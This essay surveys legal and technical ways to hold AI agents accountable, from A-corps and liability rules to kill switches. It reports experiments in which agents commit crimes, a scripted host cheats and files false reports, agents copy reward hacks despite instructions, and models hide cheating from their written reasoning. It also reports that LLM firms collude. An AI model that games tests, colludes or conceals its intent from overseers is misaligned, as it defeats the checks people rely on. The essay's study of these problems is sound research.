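Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the car's credentials beforehand, and some businesses would prefer not to check. The law should therefore eventually require agents to use A-corps in their public dealings and penalise businesses that fail to check.

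The registry alone provides only thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives and selection. A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals may lose the company's money, so it has a reason to reserve those powers for agents that share its goals. Companies whose managers misjudge which agents do will eventually be unable to pay for computing. The surviving companies should behave like single agents with coherent goals, without a regulator having to count the agents inside them.

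This kind of selection is plausible for companies that operate for years, but an agent that trades for a week may finish its task before a bad arrangement has consequences for it.

It is also unclear whether the agent loses anything when the company pays a fine. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all the company's assets if the agent's goals differed from the owner's. They suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary, but few customers are likely to welcome this. Without such a salary, a fine would influence the agent only if its task depended on the company's money.

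### Keeping the duties on people

The law professor Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that when robots and AI cause injuries, the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that because today's agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, rules that depend on intent might let people escape liability by using AI. Ayres and Balkin deny that the programs themselves are the responsible actors, and would apply objective standards to the people and companies behind them.

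In copyright law, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of arguing over each output. A similar test for spoofing might be whether the operator had capped cancellations and read the order log. This is close to CME's existing duty to supervise.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Gervais and Nay think that attributing conduct this way can have the practical effects of legal personhood without granting it. If a court accepted this for spoofing, fifty rounds of withdrawn bids might establish the intent that CME's rule requires, even though the customer was asleep.

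In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but software would make its management decisions.

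All these approaches are harder to apply when nobody can find a responsible human. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim, and could similarly seize an agent's funds.

Leibo and colleagues also suggest a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. An agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

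Money attached to an agent can compensate victims even if penalties never change what the agent does, just as selling a ship pays a creditor. Where the owner is known and solvent, Ayres and Balkin's approach seems better for now, because courts and venues already have experience judging whether people took enough care. But that approach leaves victims with nothing when a careful owner's agent breaks a rule anyway, and a deposit could help in those cases.

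### Limited liability, personhood and power

The owner of an A-corp with $5,000 in it would normally lose no more than $5,000, even if its agent did $50,000 of damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves the owner something to lose and would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could make owners pay personally if they had committed fraud, mixed the company's money with their own or given it too little capital. Limited liability would not protect owners who directed the wrongdoing.

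That reply is weaker when someone divides money among twenty A-corps, because the owner of the ten taxi companies in *Walkovszky* escaped personal liability on similar facts. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage such splitting. A substantial minimum deposit probably would discourage it, but would also exclude small customers.

Another objection is that A-corps treat software as a person with desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues answer that they are only predicting behaviour, and that the law already treats corporations as persons without supposing they have feelings. This answers the philosophical objection, but experiments are needed to test whether agents behave as predicted.

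A-corps might also accumulate so much wealth that humans lose control of the economy, or an agent might behave well only until it was rich enough to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits from automation in any case, quite possibly a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps, ban them from critical sectors and confiscate the assets of those that misbehave, and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop a rogue one. Much of this reply assumes that voters keep control of the government, which is part of what is in dispute.

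### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions on agents in a simulated town. They work at CoordX, which is developing a protocol for keeping shared records. They based the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of ten agents running on xAI's Grok turned violent and died out within four days.

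The new town also had ten Grok agents. Each took a turn every game hour and could choose from 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Across four studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues completed 79 main runs, most lasting two or three game days.

In some runs, software blocked every crime before it took effect. In others, agents could commit crimes, but victims and witnesses could report them, and a proved report brought an immediate sanction. In a third set of runs, the software signed every action but enforced nothing. Crime was about as common in these runs as in runs without signatures, so a reliable record of who did what did not by itself reduce crime.

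In the eight runs of the first two studies where the software refused to carry out crimes, it blocked 124 attempts and no crimes occurred. This was almost guaranteed, because the software disabled the only tools whose use counted as a crime. Runs that allowed a limited number of each crime were more informative. In one, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, which suggests that a venue that blocks one harmful tactic may see agents switch to another.

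Sanctions did much worse. In the second study, there were 191 crimes with no enforcement and 267 and 260 under two versions of enforcement. But agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and the study compared proof from witnesses with proof from the signed record.

| Five runs of each version | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the shared record |
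|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proved | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported one | 15 | 17 |

Sanctioned agents offended again after a median of one game hour. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a setback.

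The sanctions were also too small to deter an agent that simply weighed gains and losses. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that also set its pay, while a proved report lost it 210. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proved. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that agents still gained by committing crimes. The penalty would have had to be more than about 240 points to outweigh the gain, so the study doesn't show that agents would ignore a penalty that large.

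The agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when the shared record provided the proof, so better proof may have deterred some of them. But their prompts also included a warning that a reported crime would always be proved, and the warning alone might have had this effect.

All the agents ran on one model, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose as the worst case. Each version had only three to five runs, and nearly all the crime came from an agent whose prompt called for conflict. The researchers also have an interest in the results, because two of them designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published their code and data, so others can at least check the work.

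Other simulations have had different results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one in which agents chose to commit fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe. In another, a marketplace of 18 agents did better with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade than with costly sanctions or a court.

### When the enforcer cheats

The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's software and judged every report. While this host was honest, there were no crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organisations' agents.

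Over five runs, the host's agents committed 71 crimes. Agents filed 42 complaints about these crimes, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions. The agents did little to protect themselves. Those in the honest organisations kept filing complaints, and no agent proposed expelling anyone from the host's organisation, although the rules allowed it.

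In five further runs, each organisation checked every action for itself, and a crime could take effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it. The same cheating led to no crimes, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

The cheating was scripted, so the study doesn't show how often real venues would cheat. Some venues do have a similar conflict of interest, such as a marketplace that sells its own goods and judges complaints against its own agents. Letting other firms check the record would make cheating harder. But in the CoordX design every party holds a copy of every entry, and traders on an exchange would not want competitors to see all their orders.

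### Agents that copy a cheat

Punishing one offender is also supposed to warn others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents often copied a cheat even after seeing it rejected. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault instead.

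When a shared file showed only honest work by teammates, 4% of agents cheated, but 94% did when it showed a cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt to cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected.

Rejection is a mild consequence, and a fine or suspension might have discouraged more agents. Still, exchanges should consider that a published disciplinary notice explaining how a trader spoofed could deter human readers but give an agent a method to copy. Warnings from honest teammates worked better in Vaid's experiments. In one, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

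The results also make thick identity harder to define. The same model with the same instructions rarely cheated or nearly always cheated, depending on what it had read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. The tendency seems to have belonged mostly to the conversation, which an operator can easily end and replace.

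Penalties can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Vaid cites research in which developers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intent. A fine on a finished agent doesn't retrain it, but the same problem could arise if developers used records of fines to train later models.

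Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one kind of task, so the result may not hold for other Anthropic models or tasks.

### Penalties for colluding agents

Penalties were much more effective in an experiment on collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put pairs of language models in charge of competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and prices depended on total output. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in different products to reduce competition. Earlier research found that language models do this without being told to collude.

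Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each:

- With no rules against collusion, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs.
- A written ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement.
- With enforced penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6%. Software looked for signs of coordination in public market results and applied sanctions from a published list, which also explained how a firm could regain its standing.

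The software did not rewrite the firms' decisions, so the models must have responded to the penalties or to the published rules. The models were running firms for profit, which may explain why they behaved so differently from Anchor. A penalty that reduces profit works against their task, whereas a sanction gave Anchor more of the conflict it was set up to seek. Each market also had only two firms, and a penalised firm had no obvious way to return under another name.

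Evidence conflicts on whether simpler pricing programs respond to punishment by their rivals. In theory, a firm in a cartel avoids cutting its price because the others might start a price war (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found no such mechanism in programs that learn the value of each price by trial and error. When a rival punished them permanently, the programs undercut it anyway and absorbed the loss. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a different learning method, and in 36% of its simulations the programs learned punishments that made a one-period departure from the high price unprofitable. A regulator therefore can't assume that a penalty that deters one kind of program will deter another.

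### Refusing actions and stopping trading

A venue can refuse a forbidden action without knowing whether the agent would respond to a penalty. Brokers do this when they block an order that exceeds a spending limit. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that some brokers also keep agents away from customers' wallets, and that Robinhood's customers can disconnect an agent instantly.

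Refusing an action suits rules that software can check from the action itself. It is less useful against spoofing, where each bid can look ordinary. An exchange could instead stop agents from cancelling an order for ten seconds after placing it. This would make spoofing riskier because other traders could fill the misleading bids, but an honest agent could not withdraw a new bid if bad news broke during those ten seconds.

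Blocking actions can also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test in which an agent solved 77% of tasks with a security system called CaMeL and 84% without it. They also acknowledge that their own software can't judge whether a permitted message is misleading.

Another approach is to design agents to obey the law, as *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes. Claude's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal. But a customer who wants to break the rules can choose a less obedient model, and a broker may not be able to tell which model an outside agent uses.

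A kill switch stops agents after something has gone wrong. In a June speech that covered the risks of AI trading, *Agents of change* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, according to Seers (2026). The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI threatened financial stability.

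FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Breeden was concerned partly because agents might all react to the same trigger in the same way and make a crisis worse. Of ten major brokers and platforms that outside agents can connect to, Adoni found that nine allow Claude. A fault in one model could therefore affect customers of many firms at once, and fining those customers afterwards would not stop the losses.

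Halting a whole market also stops investors who have done nothing wrong, such as a pension fund that needs to sell. A narrower switch could cut off a single model or trading product at every broker, but orders would have to carry a reliable label showing which agent sent them. A mistaken cutoff would be easier to correct than a wrongful fine or ban, because the exchange could restore access within minutes. An agent trying to sell a falling share could still lose money in that time.
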